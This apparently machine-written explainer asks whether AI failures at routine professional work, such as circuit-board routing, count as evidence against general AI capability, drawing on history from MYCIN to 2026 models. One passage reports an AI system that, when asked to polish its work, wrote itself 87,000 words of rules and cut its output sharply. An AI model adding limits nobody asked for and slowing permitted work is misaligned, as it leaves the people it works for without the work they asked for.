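# Failures at ordinary professional work as evidence about general AI capability

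## What is the argument from failures at ordinary work?

Computers have beaten the best human players of chess and Go, and in 2026 AI systems proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics. AI systems have also failed, sometimes in the same years, at ordinary professional tasks such as laying out a circuit board or making a staff rota, which trained practitioners complete routinely and to an accepted standard. The argument from failures at ordinary work treats this contrast as evidence about general capability, the ability to perform well across many different tasks, including ones the system wasn't built or trained for. Forecasters use it to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with that ability, is a long way off. Some of the best-known failures have shrunk during 2026, so any claim about what AI cannot do needs a date and the name of a system.

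### The argument and its mirror image

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play Go, beat Lee Sedol, a professional of the highest rank. AlphaGo could not have done a technician's routine job for an afternoon, whereas a person clever enough to beat Lee could presumably learn that job in a few months. In its plainest form, the argument is that this difference shows AlphaGo's ability was narrow and general AI was further away than the victory made it look.

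The argument depends on a comparison between machines and people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) explained why skill at a task is evidence of general ability in a person but not necessarily in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it at a high level must have used some general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn much else. A machine can gain the skill in other ways, because engineers can write the knowledge in or supply more practice than any person could get through. One of Chollet's examples was OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people well below champion level found reliable ways to win within days.

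Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, made an extreme version of this argument. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system, needed 60,000 years of simulated play to reach the top league of the game StarCraft II. A human professional needs at most 23 years, on assumptions deliberately generous to the machine, so people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster. Based partly on this gap and on language models' poor performance in real-world use, Bouchard put the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand. The estimate also relied on the claim that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, which was out of date within a year, as the mathematics of 2026 showed. But the point about learning speed does not depend on that claim and still needs an answer.

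The opposite argument starts from AI's successes on hard problems. A problem that has resisted decades of effort is a severe test, and a method that solves it has shown how much it can do. A failure at some routine job may mean only that nobody has collected the examples, connected the software or paid for the work. Such gaps close once somebody wants to close them. An electronics trade column, *your move i think*, makes fun of people who keep changing their claims about what computers will never do, first master Go, then master video games, then match human experts at designing electronic systems.

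Writers on AI call this retreat the "AI effect". Each time a machine learns to do something clever, critics decide that the task never required thought. Chollet thinks the critics are mostly right. In his view, a chess program is only a product of intelligence, and that intelligence belongs to the engineers who wrote it.

Each argument has to explain away either the successes or the failures. On one view, the successes come from engineering and data, and only the failures are revealing; on the other, systems fail at tasks that developers happened to neglect. Choosing between these views requires deciding what "general" means and then explaining why a given system failed.

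### Two meanings of "general"

The main definitions of general capability concern either the range of tasks a system does well or how readily it learns new ones.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, built a formal measure around the informal idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments. An agent π has the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore carry most of the weight, and each extra bit of description halves an environment's share. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another has about a thousandth of its weight.

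Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure because it earns a lot of reward in one complicated environment and almost none elsewhere. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, usually repeats the best one and tries something random a tenth of the time. Similarly, failing to lay out a circuit board should barely lower a system's score, because the rules of that job also take a long program to write down. Missing simple patterns in many simple settings would lower it much more. Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula doesn't settle practical disputes, but it shows that a strict measure of breadth can give little weight to both championships and routine jobs.

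The *Levels of AGI* framework, published in 2023 by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades AI systems on how well they perform tasks compared with people and on the range of tasks where they reach a given standard. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", while the general systems of about 2024 reached only "Emerging AGI", the lowest level. Under this scheme, a botched circuit board is one failed task, and a system can fail many tasks and still meet the standard on most of them. Only a large number of failures across different occupations would keep it at a lower level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme divides systems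 only into narrow and general, and they propose five grades of generality instead.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their tests are adapted from ones used to measure human intelligence, and ten broad abilities each count for 10% of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories.

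The test deliberately leaves out specialised, economically valuable know-how, so a failure at circuit-board work does not in itself count against a system. It does count if it comes from a weakness in one of the ten abilities the test covers. For instance, a system may be unable to reason about where things lie in space, or a system that makes rotas may be unable to retain what the ward manager told it last month.

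Chollet's definition belongs to the learning family. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into new skills. How a machine arrives at its performance is therefore nearly all that counts for him, whereas Morris and colleagues explicitly set it aside. If a model that has never seen a circuit board fails at its first one, that shows very little, since most people would fail too. If it still fails after the instruction and practice that turn a trainee into a competent technician, that is serious evidence against its intelligence. If it succeeds after training on ten million finished boards, that is little evidence of intelligence. To judge a failure by Chollet's definition, a reader needs to know what the AI already knew and how much training it had, which a bare report that "the AI could not do the job" omits.

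*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) takes a more radical position. It rejects both the Hendrycks and the Morris definitions, partly on the ground that human thinking is not general in any meaningful way, and proposes measuring AI by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. If that is right, a list of human occupations is a narrow, human-centered standard, and a system that fails at several of them may simply have different abilities from ours.

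These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used several families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance, not under those based on psychological testing or skill acquisition. Under an economic definition, the question could not be settled without evidence that machines were replacing labour. One person did all the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular results are tentative. It is still clear that two forecasters can agree about every recorded failure and disagree about how general the machine is.

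### Jaggedness

A single level or percentage also hides the unevenness that makes the argument persuasive. Researchers call a system jagged when it is far better than people at some tasks and worse than them at others that people find no harder. GPT-5's ten scores are jagged, showing perfect mathematics but no long-term memory.

By late 2026, the word was being applied to AGI. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) described several trials of Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its public launch. Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, took AGI to mean an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that can be done on a computer, and judged that Fable almost qualified. From a single prompt, it worked out how to control a small light-up keyboard and wrote six games for it, though Mollick knew of no public instructions for the device.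 When told to launch a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a sales newsletter about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who grades business plans for a living, would have been impressed to get the result from a team of MBA students.

The shortfalls differed from the invented facts and simple errors of earlier models. Mollick asked Fable to create a fun version of a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first attempt was accurate but joyless, and its second was a children's game with bells to ring. Each problem took minutes to fix, but the model had not noticed any of them on its own. Mollick was not sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

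The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), in *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章*, relays a stranger case from Mollick's testing. Fable and a team of AI agents built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. Mollick then told them to stop making new ones and polish what they had. Output fell from hundreds a day to about ten, and the system had written itself 87,000 words of rules for the polishing.

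A technician who could not tell when a job was finished would not stay employed for long, however brilliant. But this evidence is one user's judgement of work he chose himself, with no comparison group, so it is useful mainly for describing where the gaps in ability had moved.

### What changed between AlphaGo and Claude

AlphaGo took in Go positions and put out Go moves, so it "failed" at a technician's work on circuit boards only in the sense that it never attempted any. Chollet wrote in 2019 that, as far as he knew, neither AlphaGo nor its successor AlphaZero had found a use outside board games.

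The mathematical results of 2026 came from a different kind of system. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude, the family of general models that includes Fable 5.2. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that a group of independent mathematicians announced on 21 November that the steps were valid.

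OpenAI's results cover a wider range of problems. In October the company published solutions to open problems across most areas of mathematics, all from what OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* calls an internal frontier model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems, out of roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had put to the model. It solved 63% of the 372 completely and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took, on average, about three hours of the computing that an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscriber uses, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from one prompt to one agent. For the argument from failures, this matters more than the fame of any single problem, because nobody built a system for each of these problems, as DeepMind had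 to for Go.

People give office work to models closely related to these every day, and the results often fall short of what an employer would accept. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its own work.

The argument now has a much better comparison. A sceptic in 2016 was comparing one machine's victory with a job that no machine had tried. A sceptic in 2026 can point to a single family of models that attempts both kinds of task from plain English requests, and that fails at ordinary work but solves a problem mathematicians couldn't solve for more than 160 years. Defenders can no longer excuse the failure by saying that nobody built the system for that work. But the opposing case is stronger too, because a special-purpose design no longer explains the success.

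The two halves of the comparison still do not match exactly, because OpenAI had not released the model behind its October results and a professional mathematician steered Claude towards the Riemann proof. Heavy training on mathematics may also account for some of the skill, as Chollet would suspect, though no one could have trained a model on proofs that did not yet exist. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would also not raise the score on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, since GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics.

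### Three questions in one

Discussions of AI failures tend to mix up how general a system is now, how soon general AI will come, and how soon machines will take over paid work. A failure is different evidence about each of these questions.

The argument is most direct when it concerns a present system. If a named model, properly set up, cannot make a usable rota in November 2026, then making rotas is not among its abilities at that time, and the only remaining dispute is how much that failure matters under the chosen definition of general capability.

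A failure shows what an AI system cannot do now, but not how fast AI is improving, so it is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive. The plain argument about AlphaGo moves directly from "narrow" to "further off", yet a gap can last for twenty years or close in a few months. Mollick's verdict on Fable was about the present, and he did not claim to know when general AI would arrive. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Downes, 2026) quotes him wondering "a bit anxiously" how long the jagged phase will last.

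A program that does only one job can automate it without any general capability, while a very capable system can leave a job untouched for years because of its cost or because organisations are slow to reorganise. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) argued in September that the models then available could already do weeks' worth of human work when people guided them properly, and that human institutions were the slow part. His definition of AGI excludes dealing with other people and with the physical world, and therefore most actual jobs. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise warn that their score does not directly predict automation.

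Experts' forecasts depend heavily on which milestone the question names. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which the median date for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the date by which full automation of labour became as likely as not was 2116. Those answers predate the proofs of autumn 2026 and the dates may be badly out of date, but they are 69 years apart for two milestones that many people would take for the same thing.

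## Did ordinary work resist automation after machines won at games?

Ordinary work mostly did resist automation for some years after each famous victory. Wins at chess, Jeopardy and Go all raised hopes of practical uses, but the uses that followed usually came later than people had hoped or were different from what they had hoped for. The games did not always come first, though. A program was configuring computers for paying customers 17 years before any machine beat the world chess champion.

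### Chess

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote several of the earliest AI programs, claimed in 1958 that whoever devised a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Simon was still making the claim in 1973, according to Ensmenger's *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011). The reasoning was that people need to think to play chess, so a machine that played it well would have to think too. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess, had been more careful in 1950. He wrote that success would force people either to accept that machines could think or to narrow what they meant by thinking.

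Forecasters got the timing wrong in both directions. Newell and Simon predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years, and in 1965 Simon expected that within twenty years machines would do any work a person could. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, almost thirty years later than Newell and Simon had predicted. By then some experts had become too cautious. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (1997) admitted that only a year earlier he had told an introductory AI class that computers would not beat the best human players for many years.

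Deep Blue won by searching 100 million to 200 million chess positions a second, usually looking six to eight moves ahead for each side. It scored the positions it reached and picked the move that led to the best result if the opponent replied well. Ordinary supercomputer processors did part of this work, and chips built only for chess did the rest, as Murray Campbell, one of the machine's designers, explained in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*.

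After Deep Blue, IBM set up a Deep Computing Institute to apply powerful parallel machines and clever algorithms to weather forecasting, business and genetics. Its director, William Pulleyblank, hoped the technology would become as unremarkable as a light switch, according to Dataquest's *Algorithms and parallel processing Daring To Think Deep*. In its company history *Deep Blue*, IBM credits the machine with influencing financial modelling, data mining and drug development.

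Deep Blue's credit for the uses on IBM's list is hard to assess because the machine combined a general-purpose computer, the IBM RS/6000 SP, with parts made only for chess. IndustryWeek reported that similar computers were already running hundreds of different scientific and commercial jobs at more than 2,800 sites. The chess chips and the library of openings that grandmasters helped to choose had no use outside chess. Most of the uses on IBM's list should therefore probably be credited to parallel computing, which was spreading through industry anyway. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* gives the match more credit, treating it as the signal for an age of vast data processing, but the match could have signalled that age without causing it.

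Campbell's own account supports this. He told AI Business that the rise of machine learning drove most of AI's progress since 1997. Machine learning had been too primitive to help much with Deep Blue.

Some researchers thought the pursuit of chess had harmed the field. The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists use because it is simple and breeds fast. John McCarthy (1997), in *AI as Sport*, replied that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time breeding racing flies. Ensmenger, a historian, similarly concludes that brute-force search won tournaments and drew researchers away from methods that might have carried over to other problems.

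McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, named three habits of human players that programs would need for problems harder than chess. People consider only a few promising moves, they reject a move because a similar one failed in a similar position, and they split the board into regions and think about each one separately. Early chess programs used the first two, until programmers dropped them and relied on raw computing power. Nobody yet knew how to make a computer split a board well. McCarthy called that skill "absolutely necessary for Go" and said Go programs were weak because they lacked it. AlphaGo was later built without a hand-written method for splitting the board. Its neural networks learned to judge positions from examples, and perhaps they learned something like McCarthy's splitting too. Anyone who in 1997 expected strong Go programs only after researchers understood that skill would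 have predicted them too late.

### Jeopardy

Watson, the IBM system that beat Ken Jennings at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, seemed much closer to doing useful work than Deep Blue had. It took a clue in English, searched a large set of documents for relevant passages and returned one answer, which is roughly what a clerk or junior researcher does for part of the day. IBM then set out to apply it to medicine.

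In 2012 the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston began working with IBM on a Watson-based adviser that would recommend treatments, starting with leukaemia. University of Texas auditors found that the project had cost more than $62 million by the time the contract lapsed in 2016. At that point doctors were not using the adviser to treat patients, and it did not work with the new electronic records system the hospital had adopted during the project. The auditors examined the spending and contracts but did not judge the quality of the medical advice, so their findings show that the project failed but not how much of the failure was due to Watson.

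A separate product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals, but it also ran into trouble. In September 2017 the health publication Stat reported that it was having difficulty designing personalised cancer treatments. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who had collaborated with the Watson team, explained in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) that Jeopardy questions do not need much common sense and that understanding a medical article is much harder. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

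Of the three game victories, the quiz win best supports the argument from failures, because the company behind it chose the professional task itself, spent heavily on it for years and had a strong incentive to succeed. But its medical products were not the same program as the quiz champion, though they shared its name and some of its methods.

### Go

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 was first trained on 30 million moves by expert human players, then improved by playing against itself for several months. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from the rules and used no human games. It played five million games against itself in three days, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). It then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee. A few weeks later DeepMind published AlphaZero,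 which learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method and outplayed the best specialised programs at both.

DeepMind retired AlphaGo in the spring of 2017, after it beat the top-ranked player Ke Jie. The company said it next wanted to find cures for diseases, cut energy use and invent new materials, according to Robohub's *No more playing games* (2017). With AlphaGo Zero, it also named protein folding as one of several "structured problems" that similar techniques might suit, Scientific American reported.

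Protein folding was a major success. AlphaFold, a DeepMind system, predicted the shapes of proteins so well in a 2020 competition that biologists adopted it worldwide, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold learned mainly from around 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had already worked out, whereas AlphaGo Zero had learned by playing against itself. In 2018 Quanta Magazine had imagined an approach closer to AlphaGo Zero's, in which a machine would treat folding as a game and try to beat its own best score.

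The other plans produced less. DeepMind reported in 2016 that machine learning could cut the energy for cooling Google's data centres by up to 40%, and two years later it let software control some of the cooling directly. In 2023 it published predictions of hundreds of thousands of stable new crystals, but materials scientists questioned how many were new or useful.

DeepMind eventually applied AlphaZero's method outside board games. In 2022 AlphaTensor used it to find faster ways of multiplying matrices, by turning the search into a one-player game, and in 2024 AlphaProof used a related method to prove competition problems in mathematics. Chollet's observation that the AlphaGo family had found no use outside board games was accurate in 2019 but out of date by 2022. Nearly all these uses are research problems, though, and none resembles ordinary work such as drawing up a staff rota.

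### Why Go was easy to learn

The best-known attempt to explain in advance why Go would not lead quickly to general AI came from Andrey Kurenkov, then a Stanford graduate student. Kurenkov made the case in the essay *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) and returned to it later that year in a longer piece, The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw*. Both contain the same list of properties that make a task easy for a learning program, and in Kurenkov's view Go has every one of them:

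- It is deterministic, so a move always has the same effect.
- It is discrete, because play consists of separate moves on a grid.
- It is static, and the board does not change while a player thinks.
- It is fully observable, with no hidden pieces.
- It is fully known, since the program has the exact rules from the start.
- It is single-agent. This is an odd label for a game with two players, but it fits a program that supplies its own opponent.
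- It is episodic, so each game ends and the next one starts afresh.
- It is cheap to simulate, and a computer can play millions of games.
- It is easy to score, because someone wins.

Kurenkov called Go perhaps "the hardest easy problem". In his view, it is hard only because a player can have up to 361 possible moves on a turn.

The list held up unevenly. The first essay described Dota 2, which has most of the easy properties but not all, as "far beyond our grasp right now". Within months, the longer essay reported that OpenAI's programs had beaten a team of human players at it. Kurenkov himself judged that Dota 2 is not discrete, static, fully observable, single-agent or episodic. Quanta Magazine described StarCraft II in February 2018 as a game AI still couldn't beat, but AlphaStar reached the game's top league in 2019.

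So five of the nine properties turned out to be unnecessary, given enough computing. Dota 2 and StarCraft II still shared the last two with Go: a computer could easily simulate them and tell who had won. The robotics researcher Chelsea Finn had pointed out in Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm can learn basic physics in simulation, but not the details of touching things, so a task like screwing on a bottle cap takes practice in the real world.

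AI can also fail at tasks that have the easy properties. *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* describes a category of games, some of them very simple, on which AlphaGo's training method fails.

### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, drew different conclusions from AlphaGo Zero. They had argued for years over "foom", the idea that a single AI system might improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world across most kinds of work. Hanson thought this unlikely, because competence in any field depends on a great deal of accumulated knowledge and on specialised parts that many companies would have to build.

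Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, saw AlphaGo Zero as evidence against the view that even a general AI would have to progress slowly, field by field. Centuries of human Go knowledge ought to have been a barrier, but DeepMind discarded all of it and got a better player. The design was also simpler, with one neural network instead of the original AlphaGo's two, and one laboratory had pulled far ahead of the others. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to being so strong that their makers lost interest. Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if the view were right, a system without human generality should not have advanced like this.

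Hanson replied that computer science had been producing simple, general tools with superhuman results for decades. Computers sort lists far better than people, and linear regression makes better predictions than people from the same numbers. None of these tools had brought human-level AI close, because most real problems need complicated combinations of them, and managing the complication is the hard part. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. He thought the complexity of the broadest and most capable systems would be better evidence. He had estimated that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress.

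Hanson had the stronger case about what AlphaGo Zero alone could show. A program that learned one game at a time could not show whether a simple design would be enough for all the tasks in an economy. But one reader of the exchange suggested a fair test, a long series of AI systems that grew more capable without growing more complex, and something close to that followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who returned to Yudkowsky's post a few years later, noted that OpenAI's language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 used one plain design and improved mainly by getting bigger. By 2026 the same family of models was attempting both famous conjectures and office work, which does not fit well with progress field by field over centuries.

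It does not fit all of Yudkowsky's reading either. Language models got their breadth from enormous quantities of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did without. Another commenter anticipated this in 2017, arguing that any general AI would have to learn most of what it knew from people, because facts about China, unlike facts about Go, cannot be worked out from a set of rules.

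AlphaGo's methods are still relevant to these models. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding the program with modern tools, presents AlphaGo as the clearest worked example of search, learning from experience and self-play. The interview also describes a problem that was less severe in Go. A language model may generate more than 100,000 words and word fragments before it gets a reward, which makes it hard for the simplest training methods to identify which of them contributed to the reward.

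### Radiology and driving

Late in 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have now passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists to read scans. By 2025 regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, yet American training programmes offered a record number of places in the field that year.

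Hinton's forecast was more accurate about the technology than about radiologists' jobs. By 2020, research systems matched specialists at some image-reading tasks, such as spotting breast cancer on screening mammograms. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that his forecast had been too broad, that he had meant it to be about image analysis, and that he was wrong about timing but not direction. Radiologists also decide which scan a patient needs and discuss the results with other doctors, which a tool that finds one kind of tumour does not do.

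Driving is a less clear-cut example, since most adults do it and the early optimism came from a desert race, which a Stanford University car won in 2005. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels for ride services by 2021. It never delivered them, and the company it had backed to build the software shut down in 2022. Quanta Magazine listed some of the difficulties in 2018: bad weather, cyclists, a bird flying straight at the camera, and defining a goal that weighs the passenger's destination against the law and other people's lives.

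Waymo opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By early 2026 it was selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week in a few American metropolitan areas. People still do almost all the world's driving, so the job as a whole has resisted automation. A sceptic who said in 2019 that machines could not drive commercially was right at the time, but the claim is no longer true.

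### Expert systems that came before Deep Blue

Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, described the field as advancing on one task after another, with separate strands for game-playing, theorem-proving and medical diagnosis. If the field advances this way, there is no particular reason for games to come first, and in two well-known cases they did not.

The Digital Equipment Corporation sold computers made to order. Each order listed dozens of parts, and a technician had to check that nothing was missing and work out how everything fitted into the cabinets. In 1980 the company began doing this with R1, a program from Carnegie Mellon University that it later called XCON. R1 was an expert system, meaning that its builders had questioned skilled people and turned their knowledge into hundreds of if-then rules. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98%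 accuracy, and the company estimated the savings at about $25 million a year.

R1 did an ordinary professional task commercially while chess programs were still losing to grandmasters. It could do nothing else, and people had to keep updating it as Digital brought out new products. Digital's engineers later reported changing about half of its rules every year. R1's success is a reason for caution about the argument from failures, because it shows that a program with no general ability can do a routine job well. Routine jobs are therefore not automatically a better test of generality than chess.

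MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged prescriptions from MYCIN and from human doctors for ten difficult cases of meningitis, without knowing which were MYCIN's. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five Stanford medical faculty members who took part. Ten cases is a small sample, so the result supports only the conclusion that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists.

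No hospital ever used MYCIN to treat patients. A consultation could take half an hour of typing because the program had no access to the patient's records, and nobody had settled who would be responsible if its advice did harm. By 1979 a machine could probably choose antibiotics when given the facts of the case, so the fact that doctors went on choosing them for decades did not show that the task was beyond machines. Watson's trouble with hospital records at MD Anderson almost forty years later suggests that fitting such programs into hospital work was still difficult.

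### How the choice of cases affects the answer

| Date | Milestone | Expected use | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | MYCIN matches specialists on meningitis cases | Advising doctors on antibiotics | None in treating patients |
| 1980 | R1/XCON enters service | Configuring computer orders | About 80,000 orders by 1986 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | Weather, business, genetics and finance | Similar IBM computers did such work already; the chess hardware did not transfer |
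| 2011 | Watson wins at Jeopardy! | Cancer treatment advice | MD Anderson project lapsed in 2016; IBM sold much of the health business in 2022 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol | Disease, energy and materials | Some control of data-centre cooling by 2018 |
| 2016 | Hinton's forecast, after rapid gains in image recognition | Replacing radiologists within five to ten years | Hundreds of cleared tools by 2025; radiologists still read scans in 2026 |
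| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero learns without human games | Protein folding and other structured problems | AlphaFold from 2020, by a different method; mathematics from 2022 |
| 2005 | Stanford's car wins the desert race | Driverless ride fleets by about 2021 | Paid driverless rides in some American cities by 2026 |

Hindsight strongly influenced which examples appear in this table. A victory over a champion happens on a known date in front of an audience, while machines usually take over ordinary work gradually and with little notice. Dataquest mentions in passing that airline scheduling problems that once took a mainframe many hours could be solved in minutes on a laptop, mostly because of better algorithms, but nobody counts that as a milestone. A list that started with jobs instead of games would contain many more early successes like R1.

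Companies with something to sell also supplied many of the entries in the "expected use" column. McCarthy suspected in 1997 that big companies found chess easier to justify as publicity than as research. When little comes of a corporate announcement, that is partly evidence about how reliable such announcements are, as well as about what the machines can do.

The last column depends on what counts as a descendant. AlphaFold is a practical descendant of AlphaGo if coming from the same laboratory and people is enough, but not if a descendant must learn by self-play. Both definitions are defensible, and the choice between them can change the Go rows from a success to a disappointment.

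Forecasts that named particular jobs beforehand are harder to select in this way. In March 2016, after AlphaGo's victory, The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo’s win could mean* suggested that plumbers and electricians might be safe from automation for a long time, because their work combines seeing, handling objects and coping with the unexpected. More than ten years later, that looks right. An expert report covered by Robohub in November 2026 still listed AI with a physical body among the open grand challenges. But this is a single forecast from 2016, chosen with knowledge of how 2026 turned out.

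## Why was circuit board routing left to people, and what changed in 2026?

Routing a circuit board has most of the properties that, in Kurenkov's view, made Go easy for a learning program. Copper stays where the program puts it, the whole board is in view, a computer can easily try many layouts, and software can check the result against written rules. Companies have sold autorouters, programs that draw a board's copper connections automatically, since the 1970s. Engineers still do much of the routing on complex boards themselves, mostly because each connection uses up space that later ones need and because the written rules leave out some of what makes a board work. During 2026, AI systems made a lot of progress on the first problem and much less on the second.

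### From circuit diagram to copper

A printed circuit board holds electronic components, such as chips and connectors, and joins them with copper. Each component touches the board at metal contacts called pads. The circuit diagram, or schematic, shows which pads must be connected, and engineers call each connected group a net. A net might bring power to a dozen chips or carry a single signal from a chip to a connector. Routing starts after every component has been given a position on the board, and it means drawing copper lines, called traces, until every net is complete and no two nets touch.

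Two traces on the same layer of copper cannot cross. Simple boards have copper on the front and back, and complicated ones have eight layers or more. A trace changes layer through a via, a metal-plated hole that adds cost and takes up room. Design rules set limits such as the narrowest trace and the smallest gap between two nets, and software runs a design-rule check on the finished layout. A single violation is enough to block manufacture, according to Song, Bae and colleagues (2026) in *PCBWorld*. They used KiCad, a free design program that makes 38 kinds of check.

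A board can pass all of them and still not work properly. A USB connection, for example, carries data on two wires, called a differential pair, and the receiver reads the difference between them. Engineers run the two traces side by side at nearly equal lengths so that both signals arrive together and pick up the same interference. Other signals need an unbroken sheet of copper beneath them, or some distance from a noisy power supply. Design software can enforce some of these requirements if somebody enters them for each net. Often nobody does, because an experienced engineer who sees "USB" on the diagram already knows what to do. This is an unstated constraint, a requirement that practitioners apply but the task description leaves out.

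A finished board can meet any of three standards. A connected board has every net complete. A rule-clean board is connected and passes the design-rule check. A working board does what its designer intended once a factory has built it. People who say a machine can or can't route a board often don't say which standard they mean.

### How one connection blocks another

C. Y. Lee of Bell Labs published the basic method of automatic routing in 1961. It divides the board into small squares and finds a path for one connection at a time. The program starts at one pad, writes 1 in every free square next to it, then 2 in every free square next to those, and so on. When the numbers reach the other pad, the program follows them back in descending order and lays copper along the way. The result is always a shortest path. If the numbers stop spreading before they reach the other pad, no path exists.

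A board of three rows and five columns is enough to show the difficulty. Net A has pads in the second and fourth squares of the middle row, and net B has pads in the middle of the top and bottom rows. A straight trace through the central square would complete either net. Suppose the program routes A first, marked here with an x, and then starts counting from the upper B pad:

```
2  1  B  1  2
3  A  x  A  3
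4  5  B  5  4
```

The lower B pad is six steps away, so B takes a detour round one end of A and both nets are complete. Now suppose the program routes B first and then starts counting from the left-hand A pad:

```
2  1  B  .  .
1  A  x  A  .
2  1  B  .  .
```

The numbers fill the left side of the board and stop because B's trace runs from the top edge to the bottom. Lee's method correctly found the shortest path for B, but that path blocks every path between the two A pads. A common rule of thumb is to route short nets first, which doesn't help here because the two nets are equally short. Trying every order works for two nets, but 20 nets have about 2.4 quintillion possible orders.

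The usual remedy is rip-up-and-reroute, which Song and colleagues describe as the central technique of automatic routing. When a net has no path, the program removes a trace blocking it, routes the net, and then tries to restore the removed trace. In the example this works immediately. On a crowded board, the removed trace may fit only if the program removes a third, and it can keep rerouting the same few nets. Sometimes no order works, because an early net would have to leave room for later ones by taking a longer path than it needs, which a shortest-path method never does. A second layer would let B pass underneath A, but on a busy board the second layer fills up too.

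### The 2017 trial

In 2017 an electronics designer asked why people still routed circuit boards by hand when a computer could beat the world's best Go player. *Adventures in Autorouting*, the designer's article, describes the results of running four autorouters on the same real board, a new circuit for a game system called Blinks. Many of the components had to stay in fixed places, and routing the board by hand would have taken the designer at least ten hours.

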